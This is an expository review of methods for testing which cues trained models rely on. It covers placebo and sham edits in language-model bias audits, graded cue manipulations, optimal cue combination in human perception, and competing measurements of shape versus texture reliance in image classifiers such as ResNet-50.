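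A negative control is an edit that should have no effect. The researchers kept the question about gender but made the patient one year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth showed a barely significant one (p = 0.046). In simulations with no true effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

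The question about gender is an easy positive control because the correct answer reverses, so it does not show that the test could detect a subtle bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used graded controls. They asked five models to rank applications and added artificial disparities of known size to the rankings of emergency patients. The test measured disparities of 0.25 and 0.50 rank positions as 0.19 and 0.48. It measured disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 as 0.03 and 0.08, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The largest bias in the study they were following up was 0.067 positions, so the test might miss an effect of the size in dispute.

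Their placebo also showed that one measure was faulty. When models chose the purpose of a request from a list, they labeled 70% of disguised tests for racial bias as fairness tests, but they also labeled 74% of placebo requests that way, even though all the applicants' names in those requests suggested the same race and gender. When the models described the purpose in their own words, the figures fell to 2% and 5%, so the list had apparently prompted the answer.

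### Consistent effects that rarely flip an answer

Some demographic effects remain after comparison with a paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models whether the people in 4,472 biographies were professors or nurses. Swapping a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a highly significant effect. But gender swaps changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

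The flip rate was low because the models were usually very confident. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, and a shift of 0.5 changes the answer only if the log-odds are within 0.5 of zero. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the difference in flip rates was no longer significant for the smaller model, but the shift in log-odds was still clear.

Flip rates and other measures of the size of a change also ignore its direction. Suppose the novelty response moves the log-odds by 1, up in half of cases and down in the rest, and the cue always lowers them by 0.5. The root mean square change is 1 under the placebo and √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 under the real edit. Subtracting these gives 0.12, less than a quarter of the size of the cue effect. Averaging the signed changes under the real edit gives the cue effect of −0.5, because the novelty responses cancel out.

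This weakens another of the paper's null results. In DiscrimEval, a set of imaginary decisions about people, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than matched paraphrases. The tests compared only the sizes of changes, so they could have missed a consistent shift in one direction.

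### What a null result leaves open

A non-significant difference can be compatible with a sizeable effect. If the 14.9% and 14.1% flip rates are treated as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to 4.0 percentage points. The flip rate for gender swaps might therefore be up to 4 points higher than the rate for paraphrases.

Paraphrases may also change the meaning. In a medical case, a small wording change can make a symptom sound milder or a patient sound less reliable. The paraphrase then has a real effect, and subtracting it makes the cue effect look too small. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish gender swaps from paraphrases, not as proof that gender has no effect.

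A similar problem arose in a dispute over whether scientists publish more after they start using language models. Critics repeated the analysis but identified users by markers meant to be uninformative, some of them random, and attributed any resulting pattern to the method of analysis. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) replies that real users were over-represented in these placebo groups by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. The placebo groups would therefore show part of any real effect, so finding the same pattern in them is consistent with a real effect.

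Researchers can support a claim of no important effect with an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. Vohra and Ravikiran used the published bias of 0.067 rank positions as their limit. After collecting more data on hiring, they ruled out a disadvantage for Black-sounding names greater than 0.052 positions. For lending and emergency care, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could not rule out a bias of the published size.

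### Sham passages

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to a language model's prompt. In *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, Du (2026) studied questions that a model using such a system had answered wrongly. When passages with necessary facts were missing, adding them corrected 32.8% of the answers. Deleting irrelevant passages corrected 13.6%.

These edits also changed the length of the prompt. In a separate sample, adding facts lengthened it by about 57 tokens on average, and deleting passages shortened it by about 451. Du therefore compared each edit in this sample with a sham edit. Instead of the missing facts, the sham for additions inserted the same number of passages from other questions, which a separate model had judged not to imply the answer. The sham for deletions replaced the irrelevant passages with other text of the same length in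 the same position. With length and position matched, adding facts had an effect of 22.3 percentage points and deleting passages had an effect of 10.1, so the content of the passages mattered, not just the length of the prompt. The 32.8 and 22.3 figures come from different samples, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of length.

A placebo that matches the real edit in length may still be more or less strange than it. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose between short profiles and say what a rejected profile lacked, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added either a sentence with the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. In the main comparison, 25 choices switched to the edited profile only after the relevant sentence, and 7 only after the irrelevant one.

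The two kinds of sentence differed in fluency by about 1.2 nats per token, or roughly a threefold difference in perplexity. Among the one-third of items most closely matched in fluency, the ratio of switches fell from 3.6 to 2.0 and was no longer significant, though the smaller sample may be partly responsible. The relevant sentences also came from other profiles in the same question, so 28.0% of them mentioned another candidate, compared with 4.3% of the irrelevant ones.

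The location of an edit also affected the model's choice. In a version with six profiles, Rastogi added the same irrelevant sentence either to the profile the model had rejected by name or to one it had not mentioned. In 36 cases the model switched to the edited profile only when the sentence was in the rejected profile, and in 9 cases only when it was in the unmentioned one. This was the study's strongest result, and it did not depend on the missing fact. A placebo should therefore go in the same place as the real edit.

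### Sham surgery and stuffed predators

Surgeons face a similar design problem, since an operation involves much more than the step meant to help. Beard, Cooper and colleagues (2013), in *Accounting for the placebo effect of surgery in surgical trials?*, call this step the critical surgical element. A sham operation should leave it out and keep as much of the rest as possible. Probst, Grummich and colleagues (2016), in *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery*, reviewed ten trials in which the sham was a blinded operation that did not change the patient's anatomy. Eight did not show that the real operation was better. As with edits, this does not prove that the real and sham operations were equally effective.

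In animal experiments, the choice of control determines what researchers can conclude from a difference in behavior. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the relationship between heat-mediated cognitive impairment and antipredator response*, showed wild birds called southern pied babblers a stuffed genet (a small predator) and a wooden box of similar size. They hid each object under a blanket, which they pulled away with a string. At normal temperatures, the birds spent more time watching, fleeing or giving alarm calls when they saw the genet than when they saw the box. The box controls for the sudden appearance of a strange object, but it does not look like an animal. The researchers also moved the genet slightly every five seconds and did not report moving the box.

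A harmless animal makes a closer control. *Experimentally induced antipredator responses are mediated by social and environmental factors* describes an experiment in which researchers showed nesting Seychelles warblers either a stuffed sparrow, which resembles a local nest predator, or a stuffed dove. A stronger response to the sparrow than to the dove would be better evidence that the warblers recognised a predator rather than reacting to any bird near the nest. The researchers used two sparrows in case one specimen had some peculiarity.

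### Choosing a placebo

Researchers should first list everything the real edit changes besides the cue. For text, this usually includes the number of tokens, their position, and how fluent and unusual the result is. Even swapping one word for another can make a phrase more or less unusual. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki et al., 2026) suggests that some apparent bias arises because people write "Black president" but usually just "president" for a white one, which makes "White president" an odd phrase.

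A placebo edit that is too mild makes the cue look more important than it is. *ACE-Align* (2026) tested how changing details about an imaginary survey respondent shifted a model's answers. Changing the respondent's education shifted them by 0.0944 on a measure of distance between distributions, compared with 0.0155 for changing an ID number and 0.0124 for changing the initial of a name. The gap suggests that the model did not respond equally to every edit. But an ID number or initial is such a minor detail that these placebos may understate the disruption from changing a meaningful description.

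For edits to a model's internal activity, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends using random changes that have as much impact as the real edit as controls, because changes matched only on size are too weak a control. Researchers need to measure that impact on something other than the outcome they are testing. For example, if they chose control edits that changed the diagnosis as often as gender swaps did, they would find no effect of gender regardless of how the model used it.

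The number of placebo edits needed depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher makes k placebo edits to one input, and the real edit changes the output more than any of them. If the real edit were no different from the placebos, this would happen with probability 1/(k + 1), so a result at the usual 5% level requires at least 19 placebos. For a claim about the average over many inputs, one placebo per input can be enough if the placebos vary. If the same sentence is added to every input, the result might depend on that sentence. The real edits also need to vary. Morla and colleagues note that with only five names per group, their design could not separate the effect of a group from the effects of individual names.

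*Bias in the Tails* (2026) distinguishes directional bias, in which one group consistently does better, from symmetric instability, in which names change a model's evaluations but no group consistently gains. A researcher who suspects directional bias should average the signed changes in log-odds or ratings. One who suspects symmetric instability should compare the size of each change with the effect of swapping names within the same group.

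## Varying the strength of a cue by degrees

Researchers can also vary the strength of one cue in steps and see how the output changes. If a classifier labels the cat with elephant skin "elephant", it may give texture more weight than outline, or the repainting may have made the texture strong and the outline faint. Researchers can't tell which from one picture. A series with more and more elephant skin shows how much skin it takes to change the answer, and whether the output keeps moving towards "elephant" or settles at some other output.

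### Weighting cues by their reliability

Research on perception offers a standard for how an observer should combine two cues. Suppose two cues indicate the same length, one with errors that have a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and average zero, the most precise weighted average uses these weights:

weight of cue i = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

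Here 1/σ² is 1 for the better cue and 0.25 for the worse one, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the better cue indicates 50 and the worse one 60, the estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52, which is 2 units from the better cue's value and 8 from the worse cue's. The combined variance is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the standard deviation is 0.89, lower than for either cue alone.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested this rule on sight and touch in 2002. Four people judged which of two simulated bars was taller. They saw the bars through stereo glasses and felt them through devices that pushed back against a finger and thumb. The researchers made sight less reliable by adding four levels of noise to the picture.

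They first measured each sense alone. The smallest height difference people could detect was about 8.5% by touch, 4% by sight without noise, and 20% by sight with the most noise. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations, so the rule predicts a weight for sight of about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 with the most noise.

The researchers then made the seen and felt heights of a bar differ by up to 6 mm, around an average of 55 mm, and nobody noticed the conflicts. People gave less weight to sight as the noise increased. Both this change and their precision when using both senses were close to the rule's predictions. Testing only a clear picture would have suggested that sight dominates touch, and testing only a very noisy one would have suggested the opposite.

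### Reading weights from small conflicts

Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, describe a general way to measure such weights, called perturbation analysis. The researcher shows an object in which one cue to depth differs slightly from the others. The researcher then adjusts a second object, whose cues all agree, until the two look equally deep. The weight is a slope:

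weight = change in perceived depth / change in the cue

An early experiment by Landy, Maloney and Young, in *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, used simulated spotted cylinders that rocked back and forth. The motion always indicated a depth of 6.6 cm, while the texture indicated depths from 4.4 to 8.8 cm. Perceived depth rose linearly with the depth indicated by the texture, and the slope, 0.62, was the texture's weight. When the researchers made the texture less reliable by varying the shapes of the spots, the slope fell to 0.41 and then to 0.18. The only observer for these results was one of the researchers.

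A slope of 0.62 could also arise if the observer relied on texture in 62% of trials and on motion in the rest. In that case, the observer's choices should have become less consistent as the conflict grew. The researchers found no sign of this and concluded that the observer was averaging the two cues.

Some AI models seem to switch between cues instead of blending them. In the marker experiment from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the image and the sentence each had six levels of precision. In all six models, the weight of the image rose as the image became relatively more reliable, though only 11 to 82% as much as it should have. But 39 to 78% of answers exactly matched the midpoint of the range stated in the sentence. An average image weight of 0.3 therefore often meant that a model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the others.

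A model can also be accurate and still weight cues badly. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) reports that GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from a text description. When it also had a picture, it gave the picture more weight than the picture's reliability justified.

### Large conflicts

Perturbation analysis uses small conflicts between cues because an observer may treat large ones differently. Suppose five cues indicate that an object is 2 metres away and a sixth indicates 20 metres. An equal average gives 5 metres, which none of the cues indicates. A robust estimator gives the outlier less weight. As the sixth cue moves away from the others, its influence first grows and then shrinks. The spotted-cylinder experiment found a slight flattening of this kind when the texture indicated depths up to 17.5 cm.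 The researchers did not find this compelling, partly because with only two cues there is no majority to show which is the outlier.

A large conflict may also mean that the two signals come from different sources. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) presented a flash and a burst of noise at the same time, each at one of five positions up to 10° left or right of centre. Nineteen people reported where they saw the flash and where they heard the sound.

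The researchers estimated that the errors had a standard deviation of about 2.1° for sight and 9.2° for hearing. With these values, always combining the two signals would give the flash a weight of about 0.95, so people would hear the sound almost exactly where they saw the flash. The flash actually had much less influence, and its influence fell as the distance grew. The researchers' explanation is that people estimate the probability p that the two signals have a common cause:

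estimated position of the sound = p × (estimate from both signals) + (1 − p) × (estimate from the sound alone)

The review *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* reports that people move gradually from combining signals from different senses to separating them. A model based on this idea explained 97% of the variance in people's responses, compared with 56% for a model that always combines the signals.

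Suppose that the flash has a weight of 0.8 when the signals have a common cause, and that p is 0.9 for a conflict of 2° and 0.2 for a conflict of 10°. The flash then shifts the perceived location of the sound by 0.9 × 0.8 × 2° = 1.44° for the small conflict and by 0.2 × 0.8 × 10° = 1.6° for the large one. Dividing each shift by its conflict gives apparent weights of 0.72 and 0.16. A researcher who tested only the large conflict would wrongly conclude that sight hardly affects hearing.

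Körding and colleagues also explain a strange result from an earlier experiment. When people said that the flash and the sound had different sources, they placed the sound further from the flash than it really was. This is because people tend to report a single source when they mishear the sound as close to the flash, so the trials in which they report different sources are mostly those in which they misheard it as further away. Researchers could create the same bias by analysing only the trials in which a model remarks that its inputs conflict.

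Neural networks may also respond differently to large and small conflicts between cues, even if they don't reason about common causes. The slight disagreements between outline and texture in ordinary photographs are therefore a better guide to how a classifier normally weighs these cues than an image of a cat with elephant skin.

### Graded edits for trained models

A researcher can morph a cat's outline into a dog's in ten steps, or use style transfer to partly change a picture's texture. Graded suppression weakens a cue, for example by gradually blurring an image or reducing its colour. In text, the researcher can strengthen the evidence in steps, from "she may have worked in a hospital" to "she is a nurse".

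Equal changes to a setting in the editing software may not change the strength of the cue equally. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that style transfer gives researchers no explicit control over how much shape and texture each contribute. In one example, elephant texture made the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable. Researchers therefore need to measure the strength of the cue at each step, for instance by asking people what they can recognise.

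The result also depends on how the cue is weakened. *Cue3D* (2025) tested models that reconstruct a three-dimensional object from a single picture. Widening the object's silhouette by three increasing amounts raised one model's error from 77.01 to 81.26, 95.79 and 111.42. Widening it raised another model's error by at most 2.10, but hiding parts of the object raised that model's error by 7.53, 14.76 and 21.73. If a series of edits has little effect, the researcher may therefore have chosen the wrong way to weaken the cue.

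Suppose elephant skin gradually replaces the fur in a picture of a dog. In the training data, 30% of pictures show dogs and 20% show elephants. If the classifier uses texture, each step might add the same amount to the log-odds of "elephant" against "dog", taking them from −4 to 4. If it responds only to novelty, the log-odds should drift towards their value in the training data, ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ −0.41. The table assumes that each step covers two thirds of the remaining distance to that value. It shows the probability of "elephant" as a share of the two labels' combined probability.

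| Elephant skin | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses texture | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Classifier drifts to base rates | 2% | 17% | 31% | 37% | 39% |

Both shares rise at every step, so a steady rise alone is not evidence of cue use. At 25%, the drifting classifier even seems more sensitive to texture than the one that uses it. The later steps distinguish the two, because the drifting classifier's share levels off just below 40% while the texture-using classifier's share rises far above that. A response to novelty could also be erratic, with the share rising and falling in no particular order.

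Researchers should also look at the series for each picture. An average curve can rise smoothly even if the output for every picture jumps, as long as the jumps occur at different steps.

### When the curves look the same

Some series cannot show whether a model's answers change because it uses the cue or because the inputs become less familiar. The added cue should point to a rare label, because unfamiliar inputs also shift answers toward common labels. Measuring only how often the answer changes does not separate the two explanations, since heavier paraphrases also changed more answers in the medical tests by Yang and colleagues.

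Weakening a model's only useful cue is as hard to interpret as deleting it, because the output should move towards the base rates with or without a novelty response. Leaving in a second cue that points to another answer solves this problem. If the model uses both cues, weakening the first should move the output past the base rates and towards the second cue's answer. The same reasoning helps when a cue's influence rises and then falls. A model that discounts an outlying cue should return to the answer that the other cues support, whereas a novelty response should move the output towards the base rates.

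Sensible caution can also look like drift towards the average training label. When evidence is unclear, a good estimator relies more on what it expected beforehand, so its answers move towards the middle of the expected range. Ma and colleagues looked for this in nine models that estimated lengths, positions and distances, sometimes from blurred pictures. They counted a stronger pull towards the expected value as a sign of good reasoning, unless that value had more than 90% of the weight, at which point a model is essentially giving a constant answer. The pull could still be drift when the weight is below 90%.

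One way to distinguish use of the prompt from drift towards a fixed average learned in training is to change what the model should expect. When Ma and colleagues gave the models a misleading range for earlier values, the models' errors increased. This suggests that the models were using the prompt, because drift towards a fixed average would not depend on the stated range.

Another approach is to run the same series with and without the cue. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a test using pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana. The researchers gradually drained the colour from the pictures and asked about the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". Both questions used the same picture, so its strangeness alone cannot explain a difference between the answers. With the original picture, the word "banana" made the six models 6 to 12%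 less likely to report the colour shown. At the fourth level of draining, the reduction was 10 to 36%, and it had grown in five of the six models. Those five therefore relied more on the usual colour of the named object as the colour in the image faded.

The same paper shows why the endpoint of a series matters. The researchers gave a robot-control model, OpenVLA-OFT, instructions for a different task from the one originally paired with the scene. In scenes that allowed ten tasks, it carried out the instructed task 97% of the time with the full sentence, 74% with only the content words, and 67% when words were missing at random. With gibberish or no instruction, it still carried out the intended task 10 to 13% of the time, but only because the one task it did by default, such as turning on the stove, was sometimes the intended one.

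In other scenes, where the arrangement of objects was enough to identify the task, the robot carried out the new instruction at most 1% of the time, however clear it was. A single version trained on both kinds of scene behaved similarly. A flat series can therefore mean that a model ignores a cue in one setting, even if it relies on it in another.

### Comparing doses of different cues

Two pixels of blur can't be compared directly with replacing 20% of words, because the units differ. Landy and colleagues describe the same problem in depth perception. Motion can indicate a distance in metres, while texture indicates only how distances compare with each other. An observer has to convert the cues to common units, a step the researchers call promotion, before averaging them. Researchers who compare cues in a trained model also need a common scale, such as how much each edit reduces accuracy.

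The scale should also show how sensitive a model is to each cue, not just the ratio between the two. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* notes that a model identifying the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same ratio as one that scores 80% and 20%, although the second responds far more to both cues.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, used log-odds as their scale. They gave four small models 2,765 questions, each with a picture and a passage that supported different answers. For example, the picture might show a blue sky while the passage described a grey one. They blurred the picture and replaced words in the passage, each at six levels, which made 36 versions of each question.

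As one source became less clear, the models shifted smoothly towards the other source's answer. But the curves alone do not reveal why a model follows the text. The text may be stronger evidence, the model may give text more weight, or it may have favoured that answer from the start. To separate these explanations, the researchers also tested the models with the question alone and with only one source at a time. They then fitted this equation:

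log-odds of the text's answer = prior + β_T × evidence from text + β_V × evidence from image

The prior is the log-odds with the question alone. The evidence from each source is the change in log-odds when the model is given only that source, and β_T and β_V are the weights. The researchers estimated the weights from conditions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the results when both were degraded. The equation explained 80 to 86% of the variance in three models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that used only the stronger source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less of the variance, so the models seemed to combine the two sources.

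The same weights worked almost as well when the researchers covered parts of the picture and made the passage less relevant but still fluent. The weights are therefore unlikely to be just a reaction to garbled text.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, gave text about two thirds as much weight as images. On questions about real-world scenes, the text was on average 2.88 times as strong as the image evidence, so it contributed 0.675 × 2.88 ≈ 1.94 times as much to the answer. On scanned documents, the text was 1.44 times as strong and contributed 0.661 × 1.44 ≈ 0.95 times as much. With clear inputs, the model leaned towards the text for scenes and towards the image for documents, although the relative weight it gave text was nearly the same for both.

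## Four measurements of shape and texture use in image classifiers

Researchers have long disputed whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture, and the difficulty of comparing doses of different cues is central to this dispute too. Four groups have tested the question, each with a different design. One found that networks follow texture, another that they depend mostly on local shape, a third that they can use both cues about equally well, and the most recent that they depend mostly on texture.

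All four groups tested ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies small filters across the whole picture. It is usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Making shape and texture disagree

Geirhos and colleagues removed texture from photographs by turning them into black silhouettes and line drawings. Networks recognised these far less well than people did. But networks often do badly on pictures unlike their training data, so the unfamiliar style of the pictures could have caused the gap. The researchers therefore made pictures that contained both shape and texture cues, such as the cat with elephant skin.

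The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 classes such as cats, cars and bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They used style transfer to combine the two sets into 1,280 pictures, of which 1,200 had the shape of one class and the texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, then clicked on an icon for one of the 16 classes. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

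The researchers summarised the answers with a ratio called the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks answered by texture more often than by shape.

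In a control experiment, the researchers told ten other people to ignore the shape in the same pictures and name the texture. They still showed a substantial shape bias, which suggests that people find shape hard to ignore. Another control used silhouettes filled with textures instead of style transfer. People again went mostly by shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the size of the preference depends on how the researcher combines the cues.

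Training can also change a model's shape bias. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

This design shows which cue determines the classifier's answer when shape and texture conflict in pictures of this kind, but not how much either cue contributes to recognising an ordinary photograph.

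### Faults in the ratio

The shape bias ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, and there were many of these. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) therefore also report the share of answers that match either cue. They point out that a network could get a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every picture whose texture it would otherwise have named.

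The ratio also doesn't show how strongly a network responds to each cue, since scores of 8% and 2% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the ratio can rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, even if it is no better at recognising shapes.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from a test that scores shape on its own. The test uses pairs of generated pictures that show different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant, but are made of the same 16 square patches in different arrangements. A network therefore has to use the arrangement to tell them apart. It scores a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly, and a network guessing among the nine classes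 would do that less than 2% of the time.

Training on repainted photographs greatly increased networks' shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Across 86 networks, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the score. Two vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly, scored 24% and 78%. They had similar ImageNet accuracy but differed in their training.

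The ratio also depends on which answers the researcher allows. Networks trained on ImageNet choose among 1,000 labels, but the conflict test has only 16 classes. Suppose a network's top three labels for a picture are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit is not one of the classes. The test then records "cat", although the network's own answer was "rabbit". Kim, Lee and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring CNNs on the conflict pictures:

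| | Named the shape | Named the texture | Named neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes allowed | 4% | 21% | 75% |
| Restricted to the test's classes | 20% | 30% | 50% |

With all classes allowed, three quarters of the answers matched neither cue, which is a good reason to doubt that the pictures show how CNNs handle ordinary photographs. However, restricting the classes changed the ratio for individual networks less than these averages suggest. ResNet-50's shape bias, for example, was 19% with all classes and 22% with the restricted set. The restriction also makes the comparison with people fairer, since people could choose only from the 16 icons.

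For models that answer written questions about pictures, the shape bias also depends on the question. Gavrikov and colleagues asked such models to choose a class from a list and found shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8%. By changing only the prompt, they could push the shape bias as low as 49% or as high as 72% with little effect on accuracy.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object not only to the colour and pieces of outline that the textures carry, but also to style transfer spreading the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. This is the most serious objection to the networks' results, since CNNs add up evidence from across the picture. The human results may also be skewed, because people answered by clicking on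 icons that showed silhouettes, which may have led them to look for shapes. When Kim, Lee and colleagues asked people to name both cues in the conflict pictures, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. People may therefore have chosen the shape partly because they could not recognise the texture.

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts between cues by weakening one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 classes. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose squares were about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people also took the test, choosing either a written class name or a "not clear" button.

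The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and three networks kept. CLIP is a vision transformer trained on captioned pictures.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
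| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy without texture as without global shape, and far more without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

The main weakness is that the edits were not equally strong. The researchers measured how much fine surface detail and contour structure survived each edit, at settings close to those in the experiment. The smoothing filter left 52% of the surface detail, but the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the contour structure. If the filter had removed more texture, the network might have lost more accuracy.

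Shuffling also creates straight seams that ordinary photographs don't contain, so some of the loss may be due to the images being unfamiliar. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts could affect the results, and note that some training methods alter pictures in similar ways, for example by blanking out squares. The improvement from 28 to 62% with modern training may therefore come partly from familiarity with broken-up pictures rather than less reliance on local shape.

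The scoring rule does not explain the result, although it could have exaggerated the effect of unfamiliar images. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the class a probability above 0.5, so a network that ranked the right class first but with less confidence than that would be marked wrong. When the researchers counted the top-ranked class instead, the basic ResNet-50's figure for local shape rose only from 28 to 36%, and the order of the cues stayed the same.

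The choice of photographs also matters, because the researchers mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, an average of 62% of accuracy remained when texture was reduced and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Local shape still mattered more than texture, but texture mattered more than it had in the first test. One reason may be that the full set requires finer distinctions, such as between dog breeds.

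### Showing each cue alone

Kim, Lee and colleagues replaced the conflict pictures with a set called REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture contains only one cue. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape pictures are white contours on a black background. The texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside the object, without its outline. Each class has 300 source photographs, for a total of 6,000.

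People found these pictures much clearer. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance.

| | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, REFINED-BIAS | 99% | 0.98 |
| Texture, REFINED-BIAS | 87% | 0.80 |
| Shape, conflict pictures | 78% | 0.73 |
| Texture, conflict pictures | 42% | 0.29 |

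To score a network, the researchers rank all its labels from most to least likely and find the position of the correct class:

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct class)

A correct class scores 1 if the network ranks it first, ½ if second, and 0.01 if hundredth. The researchers calculate this score separately for shape and texture, so a network can do well or badly on both. ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture.

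The separate scores show changes that can't be seen from the shape bias alone. A version of ResNet-50 trained on pictures with small adversarial changes had a shape bias of 74% on the conflict pictures, compared with 22% for the ordinary version. But its sensitivity to shape was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.56, and its sensitivity to texture had also fallen, to 0.50. Its higher shape bias therefore did not mean that it had become better at recognising shapes.

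BagNet-9, which can use only patches 9 pixels wide, scored 0.72 for texture but 0.05 for shape, which suggests that the shape pictures do require more than small details. Among ResNet-50 models trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

This design tests whether each cue alone is enough for recognition. It does not show which cue a network would follow if both were present, or which it uses in an ordinary photograph. ResNet-50's nearly equal scores also depend on the choice of classes, since hourglasses might have unusually clear shapes or strawberries unusually clear textures. When the researchers used classes without such a distinctive cue, the four kinds of training that should increase reliance on shape no longer had a significant effect on the measure of preference.

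White contours on black also resemble the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues had worried about. Kim, Lee and colleagues reply that CNNs classified 46% of their shape pictures and 63% of their texture pictures correctly, compared with 4% and 21% for the conflict pictures. But this comparison exaggerates the improvement, because a network gives only one top answer per picture, so an answer that matches the texture of a conflict picture counts as wrong on shape.

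### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that a large loss of accuracy after an edit can mean either that a network relies heavily on the edited cue or that the edit destroyed a lot of information about the class. To separate these explanations, they compare edits that make the classes equally hard to tell apart according to a fixed measure.

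They first calculate how strong the patterns of different sizes and directions are in 21 regions of each picture. They then find the combinations of these features that best separate the 16 classes in the original photographs, and measure the edited photographs in the same way. Separability, J, compares the spread between classes with the spread within them:

J = spread of the class averages around the overall average / spread of the pictures around their class averages

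Both spreads are sums of squared distances, and larger classes count for more in the first. The researchers call the proportional fall in J the Semantic Degradation Index:

index = 1 − J(edited pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J is 4 for the original pictures and 3 after blurring, the index is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues selected 800 photographs by the same procedure as Burgert and colleagues but edited them differently. They reduced texture with an ordinary blur and disrupted shape with a grid distortion, which warps the picture smoothly. They avoided shuffling because it creates seams and mixes parts of the object with the background. They applied both edits at many strengths and plotted each network's remaining accuracy against the index. At similar index values, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. The researchers conclude that these networks rely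 more on texture than on shape.

Matching may have had little to do with this reversal. Before matching, the researchers tested one typical strength of each edit, and blur already lowered accuracy more than distortion did in four of the five CNNs. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. EfficientNet, the exception, kept 75% under blur and 73% under distortion. The change in editing methods could therefore explain much of the disagreement with the earlier study.

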